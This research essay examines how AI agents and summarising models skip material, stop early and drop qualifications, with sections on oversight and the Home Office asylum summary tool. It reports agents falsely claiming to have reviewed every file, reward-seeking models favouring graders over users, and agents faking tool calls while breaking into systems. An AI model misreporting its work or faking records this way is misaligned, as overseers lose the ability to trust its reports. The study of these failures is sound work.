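TongyiDR, an agent trained for long research tasks, was the most accurate of those tested, with 56.7% of its answers correct. But 52.1% of its answers lacked support for at least one condition. Only 43.3% were wrong, so some of the correct answers were unsupported too. For the other agents, the unsupported share ranged from 62.8% to 94.9%. The ledger counted only what the searches had returned, so an agent that already knew a condition was met got no credit for it.

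Ko and colleagues then showed agents a running checklist of which conditions the evidence supported. For a simple search agent built on gpt-oss-120b, this cut unsupported answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent search longer cut unsupported answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. Showing this agent what it had not yet checked evidently helped it more than extra searching did.

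The same model kept the checklist and graded the support for the answers, which may have made the checklist look more effective than it was, although a different model judged accuracy. The checklist barely reduced TongyiDR's unsupported answers, which fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. Losing track of the conditions may therefore be a bigger problem for some agents than for others.

Shopping agents behave more like headline readers. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested them in an online shop designed to steer their choices. On a hard set of tasks with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best one. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the right product.

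### When selective reading works

Reading only part of the material can be a good method. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks with long inputs. It compared models that received the whole text with agents that had to search it and open short passages. One task was to translate a sentence in Kalamang, a small Indonesian language, using a grammar of about a million characters. The agent searched the grammar for a word from the sentence and began by reading 36 lines around a match.

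Selective reading was at least as accurate as reading everything in nearly every comparison. On LongBench v2, which has long documents of many kinds, Opus scored 67.6% with selective reading and 68.0% with the full input. On a set of questions about company reports, legal documents and similar texts, it scored 84.0% with selective reading and 65.0% without.

Some of the larger gains may come from working in several steps rather than from reading less. On LOONG, a benchmark of 1,600 questions about multiple documents, Opus's share of perfect answers rose from 38.9% to as much as 53.7% when it read selectively. But judging by the token counts, it also wrote more than 3,000 tokens per question that way, compared with only about 200 when it got the full input. On LongBench v2, where it wrote about the same amount either way, its accuracy hardly differed, so an agent that skips most of a long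 text can evidently answer as well as one that loads it all.

Each of these tasks has a specific question, which tells the agent what to search for. The OverclaimBench task is an open-ended review, and Smyth's team spread out the evidence for its defects so that no single keyword would reveal them. Selective reading therefore suits a question such as "Which bearings did the inspectors replace?" much better than "Is anything wrong with this bridge?" Even for the open question, an agent could read selectively and say which annexes it had left out. Selective reading is a fault only when the agent stops before it has enough evidence or doesn't say what is missing.

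### Why agents stop early and claim to have finished

Limits on context or run length explain little of what happened in OverclaimBench. The files fitted in the proprietary models' context windows, and every run ended because the agent chose to stop. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle long cases for patients, gives similar evidence. It allowed 150 actions per case. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 21% reached the limit. This varied by model, and Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Of the reports that clearly claimed completion, 32% were wrong. *BABA-Bench* attributes most failures to agents not finding out how to complete the case, so some may not have known what work remained.

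Agents may still have learned to stop early. Smyth and his co-authors cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to do so even when they had room to continue. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found the opposite fault in several models, most of them small, which kept querying a source after judging its results useless. When the limit rose from 8 actions to 16, agents that knew their budget typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and were no more successful.

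Agents therefore seem prone to stopping both too early and too late. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that examines each step of a search. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write software documentation, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs on this benchmark. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

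Poor judgement about when to stop explains why agents leave files unopened better than it explains why they make false claims about those files. Smyth and his co-authors suspect that agents make the false claims because training rewards them for appearing to finish the work. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work, and may prefer "I read all 240 proofs" to an honest "I read 74". Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Agents would then never have learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it, which would matter only once the work became long or tedious.

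There is some evidence that rewards contribute to misleading reports. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to follow the grader. OpenAI has since tried rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The remedy may have been too narrow, or rewards may be only part of the cause.

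Agents may choose which files to open by their names, much as headline readers choose stories by their headlines. In a few of the runs that Smyth's team describes in detail, agents skipped files whose names or folders suggested routine material, such as dashboards and cost budgets. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 skipped 22 such files, including the one that contained the only planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm. But these are hand-picked examples, and the team did not vary the names or order of the files to test for such a habit. The habit also wouldn't explain why an agent claims to have read what it skipped.

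The data rule out a full context window as the cause for the proprietary models. They can't distinguish the two accounts of training, and Smyth and his co-authors say that testing whether rewards cause overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work. The data also can't always separate a learned tendency to claim completion from losing track, because a transcript doesn't record what an agent believed. Losing track is a plausible explanation for an agent that missed three files out of 519, but not for one that opened only one proof out of 240. Showing agents a list of their unopened files just before they write the report would help, because poor record-keeping could not explain any false claims that remained.

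The size of the problem in ordinary use is also uncertain. OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and the team developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The team made the collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% and 80.4% figures therefore describe long, demanding reviews, and Smyth and his co-authors warn against applying them to everything agents do.

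## What model summaries keep and leave out

An agent that has opened every annex of a bridge report can still leave a cracked bearing out of its summary. A user who asks "Is any bearing cracked?" has told the model what to look for, and an answer that misses the bearing is wrong. When the user asks only for a summary, the model has to judge what matters most, and it can leave out the fact the reader needed even if every sentence it writes is true.

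Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission alone is not evidence of headline reading. It is evidence only if the model dropped the fact because of its position in the text, not because the model ranked it as unimportant.

### What models treat as important

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied this ranking by asking 13 models to summarise the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. Whatever survives in the shortest summary is presumably what the model ranks highest. The texts were abstracts of medical trials, sections of scientific papers and transcripts of meetings. For each type of text, the team drew up 10 to 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They then split the full text's answer into separate claims and calculated

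answerability = claims that the summary supports / all claims in the answer

Suppose an abstract reports that some patients had headaches, some had nausea, 12% had one or the other, and one went to hospital. A summary that mentions only the headaches and nausea includes two of these four facts, so it scores 0.5 on the question about side effects.

Even the 10-word trial summaries included the subject of the study and the condition treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. The shorter summaries are therefore useful for learning what a trial was about, but not for deciding whether to believe it.

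The models were consistent in what they kept in their summaries, but their choices correlated only weakly with eighteen experts' ratings of how important each question was. The models' own ratings of the questions were also a poor guide to what they kept, so asking a model to rate importance won't reliably show what it will leave out.

The experts rated each question for a whole type of text, with one example answer, and might have rated it differently for a particular document. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) also objects that the comparison doesn't control for the position or length of the information, either of which can change such an estimate substantially.

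### An exception in paragraph seven

Suppose the inspectors write a ten-paragraph version of their report. Paragraph 1 says the bridge can stay open. Paragraph 7 says lorries over 18 tonnes must not cross until engineers replace a cracked bearing. The rest covers matters such as drainage and paintwork. A model's three-sentence summary says the bridge is sound, can stay open and needs repainting, but doesn't mention the lorry restriction.

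The model may have given paragraph 7 too little weight because of its position, or it may have treated the restriction as a minor detail that it would have omitted wherever it appeared. An experimenter can test this by moving the paragraph, without rewording it, and asking for new summaries. Summaries vary between runs, so the experimenter should request perhaps 20 for each position. The table shows invented results for the two explanations.

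| Position of the restriction | Mentions if position is the cause | Mentions if the model ranks it as minor |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Paragraph 7 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Paragraph 10 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

A rise from 4 mentions to 17 is too large to be chance. If the count barely changes, position is not the problem, and the user can instead ask the model for what matters, such as every restriction on the bridge's use.

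Even the first pattern could reflect good judgement. Inspectors who put a restriction in paragraph 2 probably want people to notice it, so a careful human might also include it more often when it appears there. The experimenter could test this by telling the model that the paragraphs are in random order, and by asking people to summarise both versions. A proper study would also need many reports, because 20 summaries of one report are weak evidence about others.

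### How much summaries favour the opening

Lead bias was very strong in older summarising systems. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. If the texts have a and b words, and m of them match, then

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

"A bearing is cracked" and "The bearing on pier four is cracked" have 4 and 7 words and share 3, so the score is (2 × 3)/(4 + 7) = 0.55. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* cites an older system that scored 0.401 using only the positions of the sentences and 0.413 in full, so information about what the sentences said added almost nothing.

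People who summarise news also take a lot from the opening, so models need to be compared with them. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, compared summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, with human-written summaries from ten datasets. They took each pair of adjacent words in a summary and found where it occurred in the source. The human summaries favoured the beginning in eight of the datasets. The models generally took even more from the first 20% of the source, and their pattern differed reliably from the human one in 51 of 55 combinations of model and dataset.

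Some of this difference arose because many of the long texts didn't fit in the models' context windows, so the models never received the end. When Ravaut and his co-authors considered only the text inside the window, the summaries drew most heavily on its first and last tenths. But even in short texts that fitted completely, the models favoured openings more than people did, which truncation can't explain.

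Alessa and colleagues measured only a slight lead bias in four small or older models. Depending on the model and dataset, the summaries' average similarity to the source was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. For any one model and dataset, the beginning scored only 0.001 to 0.022 higher than the middle, in line with the low primacy scores of 4% to 8%. Human summaries of the same texts would help to show whether even that small difference is warranted.

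### Several documents in different orders

Separate articles make sense in any order, so rearranging them avoids the confusion that moving a paragraph within a document can cause. Ravaut and his co-authors put one relevant document among several unrelated ones, labelled it as relevant and told the models to summarise only that document. The summaries were noticeably worse when it was neither first nor last. Mistral-7B did best when it came first, Flan-UL2 when it came last, and GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models when it came at either end. GPT-3.5's summaries remained coherent wherever the document was, but were less informative when it was in the middle.

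In another test, Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last of five news articles about the same event and replaced the middle three with random ones. GPT-3.5 retained 90% of its average score and Llama-2-7B retained 78%. They conclude that models largely ignore the middle. This result only weakly supports that conclusion, because articles about the same event repeat each other, so a model that used all five equally could also lose little when three were replaced.

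Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, asked whether the statements in a summary are true to the source. Faithfulness in this sense differs from coverage, since a summary can leave out most of its source and still be accurate about the rest. In four of six datasets, models' summaries tended to be less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at either end.

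The team then rearranged the documents for GPT-4o by importance, which they estimated from each document's similarity to a human-written summary. The table shows the faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Source | Original order | Most important first | Most important in the middle | Most important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
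| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sets of short scientific texts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position for important news articles but the best for important sections of papers. The differences of two or three points may be noise. The original order of the news articles was random, yet it scored higher than all three rearrangements. The largest effect was with 100 documents, about 88,000 words in total, where GPT-4o's summaries were 21.9 points more faithful when the most important documents came last than when they came first, the opposite of what the comparison with headline readers would suggest.

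Those models are now old. A newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a small preference for the first article in a study by Ma (2025), *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma built 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. Ma compared the overviews with the articles using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, so it credits paraphrases.

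Articles scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when they came first than when they came second or third, and there was no reliable difference between second and third. Position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. It had no reliable effect on how much exact wording the overview shared with an article or on how well the article supported the overview's statements. This pattern resembles headline reading more than a U-shaped curve does, but the effect is small, and the evidence comes from one model and one topic.

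Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that article order had almost no effect in 13 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 181 news events, each with articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and varied which leaning came first. No model's ROUGE-1 score changed by more than 0.017, or about eight or nine matching words for a 300-word summary and a 700-word article.

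This doesn't rule out the tilt that Ma found. Huang and her co-authors had no human-written summaries, so they compared each model's summary with the source articles and reported one overall score. That score could stay the same even if a summary moved closer to the first article and further from the others.

They also ran 195 tests on five measures of fairness, and none showed a significant effect of order. But these measures could also miss a bias toward whichever side came first. One measure is the gap between the most and least represented political leanings, which could be equally large in every order if each side gained the same amount of space by coming first. A better test would compare each article's share of the summary when it comes first with its share when it comes later.

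### Qualifications that disappear

A summary can include the right finding and still lose the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It applied a result to a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective".
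- It stated a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the study already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
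|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting.

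The definition is strict enough that changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts. But the most common change was from a statement about a specific number or share of people to one about a whole category.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in this respect. The difference is smaller when expressed in percentages. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have them, which is less than twice as many.

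Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa and her co-authors used GPT-4o-mini to label sources and summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in about 22% of cases. Product reviews most often went from positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 4% for any model on either type of text. Some of the changes may be labelling errors.

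In these studies, models tend to keep the main finding and leave out its limits. Their summaries therefore resemble headlines, but this doesn't mean the models used only part of the text, as headline readers do. Medical abstracts are short, and a limit such as "in 62% of patients" is often in the same sentence as the finding, so its position is unlikely to be why models omit it. Even if paragraph 1 of the bridge report said "The bridge can stay open to vehicles under 18 tonnes", a summary could still shorten it to "The bridge can stay open".

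### How newer models compare with human writers

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) report that human-written summaries were still better than those of leading models from early 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, which included very long documents, sets of articles and texts in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. Depending on the model and dataset, the raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

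The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher than the models' on five-point scales for how informative and faithful they were. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence. Earlier studies had often found that people liked model summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and their co-authors think this was because a single overall rating combines the quality of the writing with the quality of the content. Some of the human summaries could have been in the models' training data, but the human advantage in content grew when the team used newly written ones.

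The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, while the models' summaries followed the order of the source more closely. A model can follow the source's order without lead bias if it covers all ten paragraphs and gives each a fair share of the summary. But the lorry restriction would still come near the end, whereas a human writer might move it to the top.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

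The end of a long summary is often its least reliable part. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four small models for summaries up to 30% as long as the source. They divided each summary into five equal parts, broke each part into individual facts and scored how well the source supported each fact. For Llama 3.1 8B with Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens, the scores from the first part to the last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also became less accurate towards the end, but Mistral-7B generally did not.

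Summaries don't always follow this pattern. In a comparison on news articles, the scores of human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while the scores of Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 in the last part.

The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It checks each fact against one source sentence at a time, so an accurate closing statement that combines several sentences could get a low score. When the team had GPT-4 judge Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token texts as a whole, it rated them 86.8% faithful.

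Yang and colleagues suggest that models drift away from the source as they write. In most of the models, attention shifted towards the summary's earlier words as the summary grew longer, but this happened much less in Mistral. The shift fits the pattern of errors, but attention weights alone can't show that it caused them.

Errors of this kind can look like a position bias in reading. Model summaries tend to follow the order of the source, so the end of a long summary usually covers the end of the source. A researcher who found many mistakes about a document's final pages might conclude that the model had neglected them, when it had become less accurate as its summary grew longer. Asking for a separate short summary of those pages would help distinguish between these explanations.

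Summarising a text in sections and then merging the results reduced the decline. With sources of 7,000 tokens, it raised the score of the last part of Llama's summaries from 0.64 to 0.75. But Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful with this approach than with a single request. They also tried having GPT-4o update a running summary after each document. It tended either to keep what it had written about the first document or to switch its focus to the last, so the documents in between were still underrepresented.

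## When the overseer reads only the summary

Suppose an engineer has to sign the certificate that reopens a bridge, but the inspection report and its annexes are too long to read before the deadline. The engineer instead reads a one-page summary written by a model, and relies on it the way a headline reader relies on a headline.

People who oversee AI systems are often in the same position as headline readers. An agent may produce thousands of lines of commands and results, while the person responsible for its work sees only its final message or another model's summary of the record. If the agent skipped a file or dropped a qualification, that person may not be able to tell from a fluent summary.

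### The arithmetic of loss

Suppose the bridge has one serious defect, and the agent reads all the evidence for it 60% of the time. Smyth and colleagues supply the other figures needed, since their file-reviewing agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the others. The chance that the agent's report mentions the defect is then

0.60 × 0.832 + 0.40 × 0.018 = 0.506

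or about 51%. If a second model condenses that report for the engineer and keeps 80% of its findings, the chance that the engineer hears of the defect is

0.506 × 0.80 = 0.405

or about 40%. The 60% and the 80% are invented, but the 60% is realistic for long reviews. Counting each planted defect once per run, the agents in Smyth's main experiment reported 1,718 out of 3,420, or 50%, which is roughly what the formula gives for a reading rate of 60%.

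A summary that mentions no defect is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose the engineer thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a serious defect (also an invented figure), and that the models never report a defect that isn't there. After a clean summary, the chance is still

(0.20 × 0.595) / (0.20 × 0.595 + 0.80) = 0.13

or 13%.

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the second model keeps 80% of the findings that reach it. Suppose half of all defects are obvious and half are obscure. The agent reports 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones, and the second model keeps 95% and 65% of those it receives. The average rates are 50% and 80%, which multiply to 40%, but the engineer hears about 44.5% of the defects. The losses aren't independent, because most of the findings that reach the second model are obvious ones, which it tends to keep. The 44.5% average also hides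 how few of the obscure defects get through, only 13%.

How much a summary keeps can also depend on the reader's settings. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has stored a note that its user likes short answers. With a neutral memory, 16% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers lacked a fact that was critical to the user's decision. In the worst condition, 93% did, with no indication that anything had been left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 7% to 84%. The increase was much smaller for GPT-6 Luna, from 4% to at most 12%, and for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 4% to at most 14%. Even so, someone who once asked a model for short answers might want to check that setting before asking about an important decision.

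### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

In April 2026, the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, gave all its asylum caseworkers a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. The tool turns the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. A companion tool finds and summarises policy information about claimants' home countries. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but much of its evidence comes from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests.

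The Home Office tested the summarising tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a 32% reduction. That works out to about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction between ministers' claims that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document, because the time saved is time spent reviewing the transcript. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that caseworkers relied on the summary alone. Nobody needs 49 minutes to read a summary, so they were evidently still spending time on the transcripts. They may have skimmed them, or the summary may have helped them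 find their place in a case they already knew. The evaluation, which relied on caseworkers' reports about their own work, can't distinguish these possibilities.

The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers judged a similar proportion of sampled decisions satisfactory in both groups. But technical specialists had read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and had removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested summaries that had passed a human check, whereas most summaries in live use reach the caseworker unchecked.

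| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | A sample of 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second review |

The live figures come from Home Office specialists, who failed 45 of the 203 summaries at first review. A second review covered 56 that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of these failed, or 15% of the 203. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 20%, so the live rate is probably higher than the pilot's 9%.

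The two rates measure different things, however. In the pilot, missing information was grounds for removal. According to Illingworth, the live marking form has five criteria, including whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a bad score on that criterion can't make a summary fail. A summary fails only if it scores low for consistency or reviewers judge it no use for getting one's bearings. Counting serious omissions as failures too could only raise the number of live failures or leave it unchanged.

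Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that the estimate is based on about 70,000 cases in four months because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. Even if the tool wrote only a tenth as many summaries, caseworkers received 97% of them unchecked.

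The caseworker has the transcript as well as the summary. A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. That rule is a safeguard if they follow it. However, Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript their information came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the tool simple.

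Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and the Home Office received seven such reports in four months. If 15% of even 7,000 summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers would have had about a thousand to report. So the low number of reports is probably weak evidence of the summaries' quality.

Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI wrote one. This matters most when the summary leaves something out. Suppose a claimant says on page 38 that the police came back for a second brother, and the summary mentions only the first. Every sentence in the summary could be true, but the claimant, who is most likely to notice the omission, would never read it. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection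 law.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also promised updated evaluations. Outsiders have had little evidence to check its reply against. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The ministry hasn't published the prompt behind the summaries, and it plans no independent audit. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

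There is no public evidence that a summary has changed the outcome of a claim, but very little would reveal it if one had.

### What a summary does to its reader

None of the eleven caseworkers interviewed after the second pilot thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of such influence, according to an experiment with online shoppers. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans descriptions of four products. The participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Some summaries were positive, and the researchers had rewritten others to be negative. After each step, participants rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

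The summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn an impression left by a summary, but not the reverse. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

Choosing a dog leash is very different from deciding an asylum claim, and caseworkers have training that shoppers lack. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on eleven caseworkers' impressions of their own judgement. It also suggests reading the source first as an easy precaution when both texts are available. The engineer who has only the summary can't do this, and nothing later corrects a false impression. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people read either the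 summary or the source. Those who read AI summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

Reading the source first doesn't fully protect an overseer, because a later summary can alter what people remember of it. In a September 2026 study, 19 of 20 AI summaries of short video clips left out the collision shown, and people who read a misleading summary misremembered what they had seen. The effect on memory is more relevant here than the omission rate, which comes from videos and is weak evidence of how often a model would miss a cracked bearing in a written report. Traffic footage also seems to be unusually hard for models, as it got by far the lowest scores of any type of video in *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025).

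A similar effect appears with text. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. The team included Ecker, who also ran the experiments with misleading headlines. Errors in the AI report could distort both what people remembered of the incident and how they saw it, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Two safeguards, one of them actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

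The delay may matter a great deal. Someone who has just read a transcript can notice that a summary disagrees with it, but a caseworker who returns to a case weeks after the interview remembers less to check the summary against. The Home Office designed its tool partly for caseworkers who need to refamiliarise themselves with a case.

### The case for summaries

Without a summary, often nobody would read the text at all. Suppose the evidence for the bridge's defect is on one page of a 60-page report and the engineer has time for ten pages. If the engineer picks them at random, the chance of seeing the right one is 17%, compared with 51% from the agent's report and 40% from the second summary. Including the annexes would lower the engineer's chance further. An experienced engineer would choose pages better than at random, but still couldn't read everything an agent does in a day.

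People who read the source also make mistakes, so a fair test compares decisions made with summaries to decisions made without them. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled asylum decisions had "significant or fail errors" in the year to May 2025. The summarising tool was still at the pilot stage, so it can't have caused many of these errors. Tired caseworkers with long transcripts miss things, and a good summary could help. In the pilot, 77% of those who answered the survey (only about 20 people) said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but just 42% said it gave them the right amount of information.

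The promised speed hasn't shown up in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after the April 2026 launch than in the same period of 2025. Many other things could have caused that fall, so it isn't evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down.

Researchers have long hoped that models could help people supervise work too long to check by hand. In 2021, OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tried this with whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one remained. At each step, a person could judge the model's work by comparing a short input with a shorter output, so nobody had to read the whole book to train the model. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of 6 out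 of 7, similar to the average score for summaries written by people, but they scored most of the model's summaries lower.

The method has the same weakness as the engineer's chain of summaries. A person judging a later step sees only summaries, so a fact the model dropped at the first step is missing from what they read. If each step kept 80% of the important facts, three steps would keep 51%.

OpenAI's next attempt, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), had a model point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries. This is encouraging evidence that a model can extend human oversight, but the evaluators could check each criticism against the original passage. An engineer who receives only a summary of a report and a critique of that summary can't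 make that check, and has to decide which of two models to believe.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence supports giving the overseer a record of what the agent opened. An agent's own account of its reading is almost worthless. In Smyth's experiment, agents that had seen under 10% of the material were about as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it. More capable models were no more honest about the gaps. The software that runs the agent can list the unopened files itself, and the engineer can then send the agent back to read them. If that raised the chance of reading the evidence from 60% to 100% in the earlier example, the agent's report would mention the defect 83% of the time, and the engineer would hear of it 67% of the time after the second summary.

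The agent must not be able to edit the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A record also can't show that the agent gave annex 7 any weight after opening it. The experiment had no human overseers, so we don't yet know how much such a list would improve their decisions.

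Linking each statement to its source passage would make checking quicker. Some caseworkers in the Home Office pilot said they saved little time because the summaries had no references. Users of the policy search tool, which did provide references, said they got sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. This is evidence that people want links, but not that links lead to better decisions. Links would also help readers catch false statements but not omissions, such as the claimant's second brother, because an omitted fact has no statement to link from.

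Another idea is to shuffle the source, ask for a second summary and compare the two. The benefit depends on whether the summaries miss the same things. Suppose each has a 51% chance of mentioning the defect. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one mentions it is

1 − 0.49² = 0.76

and if they always miss the same defects, it stays at 51%. The evidence on this is indirect and not very promising. Order has had only small effects on the summaries of most recent models, and Trienes and colleagues found that models are consistent in what they treat as important. A second summary would therefore probably repeat many of the first one's omissions. It is cheap, though, and any disagreement between the two shows the reader where to look in the source. Shuffling is also a poor fit for an interview transcript, where an answer may make no sense without the question before it.

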